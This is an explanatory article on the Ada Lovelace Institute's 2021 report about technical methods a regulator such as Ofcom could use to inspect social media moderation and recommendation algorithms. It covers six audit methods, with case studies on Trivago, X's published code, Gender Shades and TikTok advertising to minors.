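# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 report on technical methods for inspecting social media algorithms

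## The 2021 report and what a regulator would inspect

On 9 December 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect society, published *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms*. The report surveys algorithm audits, which are studies that collect data about how an algorithmic system behaves and analyse it for problems. Academics and journalists had already carried out dozens of these audits for their own purposes. Aneesh Pappu was the report's lead author, and Jenny Brennan, Andrew Strait, Imogen Parker and Elliot Jones contributed. They sorted the kinds of audit that a government regulator could use into six methods.

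Pappu and the contributors wrote mainly with Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in mind. Earlier that year the government had published a draft Online Safety Bill, which would require social media platforms and search engines to manage the risk of harm to their users and would let Ofcom demand information from them. The draft left secondary legislation to define which legal content would count as harmful, so Pappu and the contributors had to describe ways of measuring a platform's behaviour without a full set of legal standards to measure it against. They expected Ofcom to judge content moderation against the platform's own risk assessment and stated targets.

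The report was a desk review and included no new audit. The team read academic papers, technical documentation and policy reports, as well as white papers and draft laws in English, most of them British or European. They left out methods for detecting bias, reasoning that the bill would probably not cover bias and that others had already written about it at length. But hardly anyone had yet audited an algorithm for online safety, so the worked examples come from other fields. Several are studies of bias, including how accurately commercial software classifies faces of different skin colours and which housing advertisements reach people of different races. Readers often have to infer whether a method can find harmful posts from evidence that it can find discrimination.

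### From audit to inspection

The 2021 report's title uses "inspection" in the sense defined by *Examining the Black Box*, a paper the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote with the charity DataKind UK and published in April 2020. That paper found that people used "algorithm audit" for two different activities. Computer scientists usually meant a bias audit, a narrow test of one hypothesis that compares a system's inputs with its outputs. It is modelled on the social science experiment in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. Other people meant something closer to a financial audit. The paper called this a regulatory inspection, a broad check, using several methods, of whether an algorithmic system follows the rules or norms that apply to it. An inspection might include a bias audit, but it would also examine the organisation and people around the system,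 and it would need either the company's cooperation or legal powers to compel it. The paper found that regulators had no developed method for doing this.

On 6 August 2020 the Institute and Reset, an organisation that works on the regulation of digital media, held a workshop to find out what such a method would require. The participants worked through two scenarios about COVID-19 misinformation. In one, a recommendation algorithm amplified it; in the other, a moderation algorithm failed to catch it. The resulting briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), sorts the evidence an inspector would need into three kinds:

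- Policies are the company's rules. What does it consider harmful, and does it intend to remove such content, demote it or label it?
- Processes are the means of carrying out the rules. Who or what flags a post, who reviews it, which languages do the reviewers cover, and how much does the company spend on the work?
- Outcomes are the results. How much harmful content did the company identify, what share of removals did a person review, and how many users appealed?

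The 2021 report adopts this scheme, which explains its warning that a technical audit alone is not an inspection. Most of the six methods produce evidence about outcomes. Suppose an audit finds that three per cent of posts about vaccines make false medical claims. The company may permit such claims, or it may forbid them but have too few reviewers who read the language or software that fails to recognise them. Each explanation calls for a different response from the regulator, but the audit's figure is consistent with all of them.

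Documents and interviews only record what a company claims to do, so a regulator needs to check outcomes to see whether the claims are true. The workshop participants pointed out that platforms can choose which statistics to report and that employees may feel pressure in an interview. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Reset also cited a study by the campaign group Avaaz of 100 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook. Facebook had publicly committed to fighting such material, but 41% of the items were still on the platform without a warning label.

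The Ada Lovelace Institute borrows its definition of accountability from the sociologist Mark Bovens: a company is accountable when somebody can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A regulator can do all three if the law grants it the powers, but an academic who publishes an audit can do little more than hope the findings lead to public pressure.

### The two systems under inspection

Platforms run many algorithms, and the report concentrates on those used for content moderation and content recommendation. Moderation means finding posts that break the law or the platform's rules and removing, demoting or labelling them. Recommendation means choosing and ranking what each user sees. YouTube, for example, uses one algorithm to automate some moderation decisions and another to suggest videos.

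For this part of the report, Pappu and the contributors relied on *Algorithmic Content Moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020), which distinguishes between matching and prediction in automated moderation. A matching system compares each new upload with a database of known harmful material. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, converts images that a human moderator has identified as child sexual abuse into numerical codes, or hashes, then computes the hash of each new image and looks for a match. Such systems can tolerate small alterations to an image, but they cannot recognise abuse that nobody has yet added to the database. A predictive system can try to recognise new material. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and the classifier estimates how likely a new post is to be harmful. Email spam filters work this way. The classifier will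 miss some harmful posts and flag some innocent ones.

Systems also differ in what they do after identifying a post. Some block or remove it at once, usually with a right of appeal to a human reviewer. Platforms typically use PhotoDNA this way, and Facebook used a shared industry database of hashes to stop copies of the Christchurch terrorist's video. Other systems only flag a post for human review or move it up the reviewers' queue. The difference matters to an inspector because a wrongful automatic removal is the software's error, while the outcome of a flag also depends on the reviewers. For systems that only flag posts, a count of harmful posts left online therefore measures the software and the reviewers together.

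Recommendation systems mostly use collaborative filtering, content-based filtering or a mixture of the two. In a simple example, Ana and Ben have each given five stars to the same two heist films and one star to the same musical. Ben has also given five stars to a documentary about fishing, which Ana has not seen. Collaborative filtering matches Ana with Ben because their ratings are similar, predicts that she will like what he liked, and recommends the documentary. Content-based filtering uses the attributes of the films Ana enjoyed, not other users' ratings. Both films are tagged "heist", so it recommends another heist film.

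If the documentary were instead a video making false claims about vaccines, collaborative filtering would use Ben's activity to recommend it to Ana by the same calculation, even though no engineer chose the video and nothing in the program refers to vaccines. An ordinary algorithm can therefore produce harmful recommendations from the data its users supply. Users with different tastes also get different recommendations, so an auditor who looks at one account learns little about what the platform shows everyone else.

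### Six methods and where they came from

The table sets out the methods that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for studying these systems, with the weaknesses it identified in 2021.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | What did the designers intend, and what does the system optimise for? | Source code, or a plain-language description of its steps | Code reveals little about effects, and large codebases defeat even the company's own engineers |
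| User survey | What do users say they have experienced? | Willing respondents; nothing from the platform | Memory is unreliable, and respondents may feel pressure to answer a certain way |
| Scraping audit | What appears on the platform's pages, and how often? | Pages that the auditor's software can load | A small change to the page layout can break the software |
| API audit | Much the same, with easier collection | A data channel that the platform provides | The platform decides what data the channel carries |
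| Sock-puppet audit | What would a user with a given profile see? | Simulated accounts on the platform | A simulated user is only a proxy for a real one |
| Crowd-sourced audit | What do real users see? | Consenting users who record their experience, often through a browser extension | Each platform needs its own tool, and the tools had worked only on desktop computers |

Pappu and the contributors adapted the list from two earlier works. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed five designs for detecting discrimination on internet platforms: the code audit, the "noninvasive user audit", the scraping audit, the sock-puppet audit and the crowdsourced audit. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) used a version of these categories to classify 62 published audits. Bandy also commented on a draft of the Institute's report.

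Sandvig and Bandy had each treated collection through an API as a form of scraping, but the 2021 report made it a separate method. This makes sense for a regulator, because Ofcom might be able to order a platform to build a data channel, while an academic has to use whatever the platform offers. The report also restored the user survey. Bandy had excluded nine studies of users' experiences and perceptions because they examined people's behaviour rather than the machine's. Bandy also had a separate category for "carrier puppets", simulated users whose activity alters the real system and may affect other people. The report mentions these only as a possible problem with sock puppets.

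The 2021 report also changes the crowdsourced audit in a way that affects what the method can prove. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues described hiring testers to carry out assigned tasks, such as running the same search from many countries. The Institute's main example is a paid panel whose members browse as usual while software records what they see. This is closer to what Sandvig and colleagues called a noninvasive user audit, for which they suggested browser plug-ins to avoid relying on users' memories.

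Bandy's counts indicate how much experience researchers had with each method. Of the 62 studies, 30 used scraping, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets, 4 were code audits and 3 used carrier puppets. The total is 65 because three studies combined two methods. The scraping count includes studies that used APIs, such as Gender Shades, the audit of facial analysis software that the Institute presents as its example of an API audit.

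Few of the studies in the same review concerned social media. There were 30 studies of Google and 8 of Facebook. By type of system, 25 studies examined search and 8 examined recommendation. Moderation had no category of its own, although one study of comment moderation on YouTube appears under language processing. The Institute therefore had almost no earlier audits of moderation algorithms to draw on when it proposed that Ofcom audit them.

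### Describing what a system shows and finding the cause

The six methods also differ in the kind of conclusion they support. An auditor might record 1,000 posts from the feeds of 15-year-olds and 1,000 from the feeds of 40-year-olds, and find 40 posts promoting extreme diets in the first set and 10 in the second. If the samples are representative, this is a useful description of what each group is shown, but it does not establish that the platform's algorithm favours such posts for teenagers. The teenagers may follow more accounts that publish them, or have friends who share them. The moderation software may also miss the slang that teenagers use.

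To find the cause, an auditor has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. Sandvig and colleagues took this idea from experiments with job applications. Researchers send employers equivalent CVs and choose at random whether each employer sees a name that suggests a white applicant or one that suggests a Black applicant. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the name is the reason. The equivalent on a platform would be a set of accounts that behave identically and differ only in their stated age.

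User surveys and scraping audits involve no such manipulation, so the Ada Lovelace Institute says they can be used only for description and correlation. It says the same of API audits. Sock-puppet audits are closer to experiments because the auditor controls the accounts. Bandy writes that crowd-sourced audits can support some causal inferences, whereas the Institute warns that they cannot show that a recommendation algorithm caused the differences between groups of users. Both can be right, because a crowd-sourced audit resembles an experiment when testers carry out assigned tasks, but not when they browse as usual.

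The Institute is less clear about code audits. It states in one heading that they identify problematic behaviours but not causes. In the paragraph below, it says nearly the opposite. There, a regulator would need a code audit to find the cause of a problem but not to establish that the problem exists, and a code audit might not be enough to establish that. The paragraph is more plausible, because even a well-run experiment with simulated accounts shows only that the platform as a whole responds to a user's age. An inspector has to look inside the platform to find out whether the ranking, the moderation software or a human reviewer is responsible.

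How much this matters depends on what the law requires. The Institute suggests that a regulator will usually find it easier, and so preferable, to show that a problem exists than to explain it. A sound description is enough to answer one of the questions at the start of its report, whether platforms recommend harmful content to children. Another of those questions is whether a platform's algorithms disproportionately amplify COVID-19 misinformation. Amplifying a post means giving it more reach than it would otherwise have had, so Ofcom could not answer that question by counting posts. It would need a comparison, for instance with a feed that shows the same posts in chronological order.

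## Code audits, user surveys, scraping and API audits

A code audit is the most direct way to find out why a platform ranks posts as it does. Specialists read the ranking program's source code, run it on chosen inputs to see what comes out, or do both. What they can learn depends on their access. At the lowest level that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, they cannot run the algorithm. A 2016 study of Facebook's News Feed, for example, had to infer the algorithm's priorities from patents, press releases and financial filings. At the highest level, auditors can run the system, inspect its training data and read its learning objective, the quantity that engineers trained it to maximise. If the objective is time spent watching, an inspector knows to check for videos that are harmful but hard to stop watching.

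Pappu and the contributors advise Ofcom to focus on pseudocode, a plain-English description of each step an algorithm takes. For a recommender, it would list which facts about a user decide whether a post is relevant and which count most. A person can read pseudocode in reasonable time, but seldom a large platform's whole codebase. Reading every line would also be a poor way to find harm, because harm usually arises when ordinary code operates on users' data, as with Ana's vaccine video.

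Code audits do sometimes reveal faults. The Institute cites an audit of forensic DNA software in which reviewers found an undisclosed function that discarded data. The function could wrongly increase the number of people the system included as possible matches. But unlike a social media feed, that software had a narrow task with a right answer.

Because the company writes the pseudocode, the Institute wants Ofcom to be able to check it against the code, using its own specialists or hired ones. The Institute warns that a leak would help people design posts that evade moderation, and mentions a proposal for a trusted third party to hold the code so that the regulator doesn't have to see all of it.

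### Trivago's hotel rankings

An Australian court case shows what such a check involves. Trivago's website compares the prices that booking sites charge for a hotel and displays one offer prominently in green. Booking sites bid for that position by offering Trivago a fee per click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in 2018, alleging that it misled people into believing the green offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage.

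The Institute describes the evidence as a manual review of the ranking algorithm, but it was much more extensive, according to the Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020). The ACCC called Victor Bajanov, a data analyst, and Trivago called David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist. They had source code, pseudocode and written descriptions, along with data on real offers in four cities on three dates. The algorithm gave every offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score got the green position. Bajanov at first lacked the weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, so he reverse-engineered the formula. The experts testified in closed court to protect Trivago's secrets.

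They agreed that in 66.8% of listings Trivago had not chosen the cheapest offer. In those cases, the fee per click explained the choice more often than any other factor. Neither finding was visible in the code alone, because both depended on what booking sites had charged and bid.

The experts disagreed about which input mattered most. Bajanov trained a model to predict the winning offers and gave the fee a relative importance of 53% to 59%, against about 1% for price. Parkes altered the inputs to Trivago's own formula and observed how the winner changed. He put price first, at 46% to 60%, and the fee second, at 34% to 45%. He explained that serious contenders had converged on similar prices, so the fee acted as a tiebreaker. In a joint report, the experts accepted that each method was valid for a different question. Bajanov had explained past results, and Parkes had estimated what would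 happen if a price or bid changed. An inspector would have to decide which question is legally relevant. The judge did not need to, because the fee was very significant on either analysis.

Neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated one input, the "landing page score". Trivago adjusted each bid using a value that depended heavily on this score, which it had described as a measure of the quality of the booking site's page. Trivago called none of its employees to testify, and the judge refused to accept that the score worked as described. The Federal Court of Australia upheld the result on appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), and the ACCC later announced penalties of A$44.7 million. A regulator that relies on pseudocode also needs to be able to treat a company's description as unproved, as the court did.

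### What X's published code revealed

Trivago's algorithm was a single formula with few inputs. The code behind a social media feed is much larger, and for years hardly anyone outside the platforms could read it. X, formerly Twitter, released substantial parts of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, used the update to test how much an outside code audit can reveal.

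The release has about 615,000 lines, so they worked backwards. They started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision to the components and data that produced it. They set aside any code that the current system never calls. When a trail led to something missing from the release, they recorded a dead end. They also sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
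|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | A reduction for posts from accounts the user does not follow, set to 0.75 by default |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service, and what comes back | Labels from Grok, X's language model |
| Opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts eligible for extra distribution |

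The general design was clear. X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the post its score. But the model is not in the release, and all 30 of the published weights are set to zero because X supplies the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore tell that X predicts likes and replies, but not how much weight it gives each. They also found filters that can remove posts Grok has labelled as spam, but no definition of spam. They recorded 13 dead ends, including the parts of the system that most affect what people see.

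Old code could also mislead the audit. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by four when the viewer followed them and by two otherwise. In the 2025 release, those boosts are either gone or in code that no longer runs. The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but its effect is unknown. Elsewhere in the abandoned files, Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings that no longer exist. They would have mistaken these for dead ends if they had not checked which code was still in use.

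The auditors could not confirm that X runs the code it published, and in January 2026 X released a rewritten version that they did not analyse. Still, the audit supports the Institute's doubts about reading code to find harm. It also qualifies the Institute's claim that a regulator needs a code audit to find causes. The code narrowed down the possible causes, but confirming one would require the values in use and a way to run the model, for instance on two identical posts from accounts that differ only in having a checkmark. A regulator with legal powers could demand both. It would also need Grok's instructions and the labels Grok assigned, since a language model may label the same post differently if run again.

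### Asking users

To run a user survey, the inspector chooses a population, such as 13- to 17-year-olds, and recruits a sample with enough people from each group of interest. The inspector then asks them what they have seen and compares the answers. The Institute recommends surveys for deciding what to investigate next.

The report's main example of a user survey is a weekly one that Ofcom commissioned during the pandemic. Ofcom's *Covid-19 news and information* (2020) gives the results for 27 to 29 March, the first weekend after the prime minister told people to stay at home. Of about 2,200 people, 46% said they had come across false or misleading information about the virus in the past week. The figure was 58% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 33% among people aged 65 or over. By social grade, it ranged from 53% in the top two grades to 36% in the bottom two.

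These differences are hard to interpret because the question, which appears in the summary edition of Ofcom's *Covid-19 news and information*, asked whether people had come across anything "that you think has been false or misleading". Someone who believed a false claim would answer no, while someone who saw the BBC debunk it might answer yes, because, as Ofcom acknowledged, the wording did not separate misinformation from reports about it. Survey answers alone cannot show whether people in the higher grades saw more false claims, recognised more of them, or read more fact-checks.

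Respondents may also misremember, since they had to recall a whole week and a quarter of them were getting news about the virus 20 or more times a day. Some may give the answer they think is expected. In the same survey, 98% said they were following the advice on social distancing closely, and Ofcom had no way to know how many were.

The Institute cites the survey as evidence that people named social media as one of the largest sources of misinformation. The findings for the first week do not show where respondents saw the misinformation. Even a reliable breakdown by platform would not show whether an algorithm had promoted the posts or friends had sent them. Ofcom's advantage over an academic is mostly money, since recruiting enough children of each age is expensive. If Ofcom also has the power to demand a platform's records, it can compare what people remember with what the platform showed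 them.

### Scraping

Scraping records what is on a page, so the audit doesn't depend on people's memories. The auditor writes a program that loads pages, finds the relevant items in the HTML and saves them for analysis. The auditor has to choose which pages or search terms to sample, whether to collect data once or repeatedly over time, and whether the program should log in. Without logging in, the program can collect public pages but no personal feed. If it logs in with a single account, the only personal feed it can collect is that account's.

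In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues used scraping to study TaskRabbit, where people hire help with household jobs, and Fiverr, where they hire people for online work such as logo design. In late 2015 they collected about 13,500 worker profiles, with ratings, reviews and positions in search results. The sites did not publish workers' race or gender, so the researchers had people label the profile photographs to capture what customers would perceive. They then used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding constant other recorded factors, such as the number of jobs a worker had completed.

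On both TaskRabbit and Fiverr, workers whom the labellers perceived as Black had lower ratings than similarly qualified workers perceived as white. On TaskRabbit, race and gender also correlated with search position, although the disadvantaged group varied by city. Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* reported average positions of 6.5 for white men and 7.4 for Black men, but Black and Asian women ranked above white women. The researchers found no such correlation in Fiverr's search results.

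They did not know where the customers lived, and this could distort the estimates. Suppose customers prefer workers who live nearby, and the city is segregated. If a worker's outcome *y* depends on race *r* and distance *d*, the full model is

*y* = *a* + *b r* + *c d*.

A researcher without data on distance can only regress *y* on *r*. The estimated effect of race is then *b* + *c k*, where *k* is the average difference in distance between the two racial groups. If each extra mile lowers a worker's ranking by half a place, and Black workers live two miles further from customers on average, the regression will show a one-place gap even when *b* is zero. A larger sample would not remove this omitted-variable bias, but a regulator could demand the missing locations. Because of this bias, Hannák and colleagues made no claim about causes.

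Scrapers also break easily. A program might look for the text of each post in a part of the page labelled "post-text". If the platform's designers rename that part, the program will find nothing, or it may keep saving the wrong text until someone notices. The Institute considers requiring every platform to adopt a standard layout, but points out that this would burden the companies and make it easier for anyone to harvest personal data. Clearview AI, for example, built its facial recognition tool from photographs scraped from social media.

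Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) point out in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that one violation is enough to prove that a platform has broken an exact rule, but finding none seldom proves that it complies. If one search in 1,000 returns prohibited material, an inspector who makes 1,000 random searches still has a 37% chance of seeing none. The rule has to be exact because a program can check whether a platform shows advertisements to users who give their age as under nine, but not whether it shows those users "shocking" videos, unless somebody defines "shocking".

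### Whether scraping is lawful

Platforms' terms of service often forbid scraping. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking these terms might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that breaching a website's terms, including to conduct an audit, does not violate the Act.

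The case was *Van Buren v. United States*, and it decided less than that. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. The majority did object that the government's reading of the law would criminalise breaking websites' terms. But the case did not involve scraping or an audit, and a footnote left open whether limits written into contracts or policies can determine what access is authorised. The Institute's other authority, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), is more relevant. Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination. A district judge in Washington found that breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Act,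 but other courts need not follow that opinion.

Contract and copyright law can also obstruct audits in the public interest, according to Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing mainly about French and EU law, conclude that an outside auditor without a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, risks prosecution whatever the audit finds. The Institute therefore had stronger grounds for recommending that Parliament give Ofcom explicit permission to scrape, and that Ofcom help clarify the position of independent researchers.

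### API audits

With an API, the auditor does not have to extract data from a page. The auditor's program identifies itself with a key, sends a request such as "all public posts containing this word", and receives the results in a form that software can read. Changes to the page's design do not affect this process. The platform can give different keys different levels of access.

The best-known API audit is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They assembled 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, balanced by gender and skin type, and submitted them to commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. According to Le Merrer and colleagues, accuracy was 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points lower for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points lower for darker faces than for lighter ones. The two disadvantages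 compounded, with error rates reaching 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit did not examine, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity helped, though the companies may have had other reasons to improve.

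Gender Shades tested the same product that customers used, because the companies sold access to their classifiers through the API. An inspector of social media couldn't assume the same, because a platform's users look at an app or website, and the API is a separate channel that may return something different from what they see.

The Institute's most ambitious proposal is an API that only Ofcom could use. In the Institute's example, Ofcom would request the feeds of a sample of real users. The platform would remove their identities but keep characteristics relevant to the inspection, such as age. Ofcom could then measure how much harmful material the platform recommends to 15-year-olds. The API might also let Ofcom query the moderation and recommendation systems separately, which scraping cannot do. The platform's engineers would have to build the API and keep it secure.

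Ofcom would need to check whether the data a platform provided matched what users saw. The Institute suggests scraping some pages or gaining access to the APIs that the website itself uses. Scrapers can still break, and scraped pages are a fair comparison only if they come from the same account at the same moment as the platform's data, because a feed can change each time it loads. Ofcom would also have to choose the sample itself or verify how the platform chose it, since accurate feeds from an unrepresentative group of users would still be misleading.

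Since 2021, platforms have made their existing APIs less useful to outsiders. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, traced the changes at four companies up to the end of 2024:

- X gave approved academics up to 10 million posts a month from 2021, then closed the programme in 2023. Its paid plans cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for a million.
- Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests in July 2023, or about $12,000 for a project that makes 50 million requests a year. Pushshift, an archive that many researchers had used, lost its access.
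- Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, if they belong to an eligible institution.
- TikTok had offered researchers no API before 2023. The one it introduced has strict entry conditions, and other researchers have found problems with the quality of its data.

Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms restricted access as they came to rely more on AI. Their evidence is a list of product launches paired with restrictions from around the same time. This is weak support for a general pattern, but the closures and prices are well documented. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of EU law. Bekavac and Mayer note that one of the breaches concerned researchers' access to data.

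Cheaper access would not fill every gap, because Burnat and Davidson found no research API that reported how far an algorithm had amplified a post, and none that supplied removed posts or the reasons for removing them. Inspectors would need the amplification data to examine recommendation and the removal data to examine moderation, so Ofcom would have to specify both in any API it ordered a platform to build.

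## Sock-puppet and crowd-sourced audits

To find out what a platform shows a 13-year-old without waiting for the platform to supply data, an auditor can open an account with a 13-year-old's date of birth, use it as a 13-year-old might, and record what appears. This is a sock-puppet audit if software operates the account. In a crowd-sourced audit, real users record what the platform shows them.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

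Suppose an inspector suspects that a video platform recommends extreme diets to children. The audit would have seven steps:

1. State a question that counting can answer, such as whether accounts with a stated age of 13 receive a larger share of extreme-diet videos than accounts with a stated age of 30.
2. Define the profiles. The two groups should have the same locations, devices and interests, and differ only in age.
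3. Train the accounts. A new account has no history, so the software searches for chosen topics and watches or likes the results until the feed adapts.
4. Check that the platform treats the accounts as intended.
5. Run both groups at the same times and record every recommendation, including the videos that the software skips.
6. Label the videos, preferably without knowing which account received them.
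7. Compare the groups, allowing for differences between accounts in the same group.

The fourth step is hardest when the platform never asks for the characteristic under study. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) studied whether housing advertisements and property listings varied with a user's race and gender. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the researchers trained each profile by having software visit the websites that members of the relevant group visited most. To verify the profiles, they chose a category of advertisement typical of the group but unrelated to the features used in training. They then tested whether profiles that differed only in the characteristic of interest received a different number or mix of these advertisements.

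In a hypothetical audit of housing advertisements, software might train a "female" profile by visiting fashion sites. If the profile is later shown advertisements for the same shops, that may mean only that the shops track their visitors. Extra advertisements for women's razors would be better evidence that the advertising system had inferred the user's gender. Housing advertisements would be useless for this check, because the researchers would keep only the profiles that already showed the difference they were looking for.

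The audit ran from December 2018 to March 2019. Karahalios (2020), a member of the team, published the data, which include the image of each advertisement, the page it appeared on and the training the profile had received. Asplund and colleagues found that the number and type of housing advertisements varied with race, and that property recommendations varied with gender. They were studying what they called indirect discrimination, in which outcomes correlate with race or gender even if the system neither holds nor uses that information. Their check could not show what label, if any, the system had attached to a profile.

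The Institute suggests that Ofcom encourage platforms to let auditors simulate a profile with a chosen inferred characteristic. That would remove the need for training, but Ofcom would have to trust the platform to treat the simulated profile as it treats real users.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. But the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so if a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly, the resulting video falls outside the ban.

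Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used sock puppets to test how much this exception matters on TikTok. They created pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender, interest and apparent location in Germany. Each account first searched for its assigned topic until it had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed. A language model checked each video's description against the topic. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

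A second model examined three frames from each video and sorted the commercial ones into paid advertisements, which carry TikTok's label, and promotions by creators or brands, disclosed or not. The researchers ran eight accounts but dropped the two interested in politics, because the model performed poorly on feeds full of AI-generated satire and Pakistani political news. The other six received 7,095 videos, of which the model classified 1,346 as commercial.

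| Account | Videos received | Paid advertisements | Paid advertisements matching the interest | Other promotions | Other promotions matching the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 651 | 21 | 1 (5%) | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, age 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, age 17 | 876 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, age 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
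| Gaming, age 16 | 868 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, age 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

Only 14 of the 237 promotions outside the legal definition that reached the minors carried a disclosure label. Solarova and colleagues measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference was 84 to 93 percentage points for the minors' promotions and 10 to 16 points for the adults' paid advertisements, which the law allows platforms to personalise. The researchers conclude that profiling was five to eight times as strong for the minors as for the adults.

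Most of that contrast is between kinds of advertising, because the adults' promotions also had differences of 60 to 87 points. The accounts' behaviour also explains some of it. An account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of them, and the promotions in that feed will tend to be about beauty. To show that TikTok personalises promotions more than other posts, the researchers would have had to compare them with the non-commercial videos in the same feed. Their legal argument doesn't depend on this comparison, since minors received promotions that matched their interests either way.

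The evidence that TikTok obeys the existing ban is weaker, because the three minors' accounts received only 28 paid advertisements in total. In the gaming account, three of seven advertisements matched the interest, compared with two of 21 in the other minors' accounts. The researchers found this difference statistically significant, although they say the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

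The labels may also contain errors. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification of the advertising in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. Mistakes at that rate could not produce a difference of 84 points, but they could affect a comparison between two small shares of a feed.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Solarova and colleagues used one account for each combination of age and interest, and their significance tests treated every advertisement as an independent observation. But the videos an account receives depend on what it watched earlier, so videos from the same feed tend to be similar.

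The following example is invented. An auditor sets 50 accounts to age 13 and 50 to age 30, and each receives 200 videos. Reviewers find that 3% of the children's videos are harmful and 2% of the adults'. With 10,000 videos in each group, the pooled share is 2.5%, so a test that treats all 20,000 as independent gives

*z* = (0.03 − 0.02) / √(0.025 × 0.975 × 2/10,000) ≈ 4.5.

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this looks like overwhelming evidence. Now suppose that whether one video is harmful has a correlation of 0.05 with whether another in the same account is. With *m* videos per account and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

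1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95.

The 10,000 videos in each group therefore provide only as much information as about 913 independent ones. Dividing 4.5 by the square root of 10.95 gives a *z* of 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the auditor would need about 210 accounts per group. Collecting more videos from the original accounts would hardly help. Doubling the videos to 400 per account would raise *z* only from 1.37 to 1.40, and no number of videos would raise it above 1.43. Doubling the number of accounts would raise it to 1.94.

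The correlation for a real platform might be higher or lower than 0.05, and an auditor would have to estimate it from a pilot with several identical accounts. The TikTok study had no identical accounts. Its finding about promotions is still fairly secure, because the gap was very large and appeared in all three minors' accounts. The evidence that TikTok shows minors fewer paid advertisements is less clear. The fitness and gaming pairs fit that pattern, but in the beauty pair the 16-year-old's account received 21 advertisements and the 21-year-old's received six.

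### Simulated behaviour and detection

Using more accounts reduces the effect of chance but does not make the accounts behave like people. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, point out that researchers often build a puppet's history artificially, for example by having it watch only misinformation. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their puppets, which had one interest each and no history before the study. A real 16-year-old might follow friends, football and cookery on an account they have used for three years.

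One remedy is to base the script on real behaviour. The Institute describes a study of the *New York Times* website in which some puppets clicked on articles at random and others clicked on those that specific Twitter users had shared. The research company Revealing Reality (2023) piloted "avatar" accounts for Ofcom, modelled on the behaviour and interests of real children under 13.

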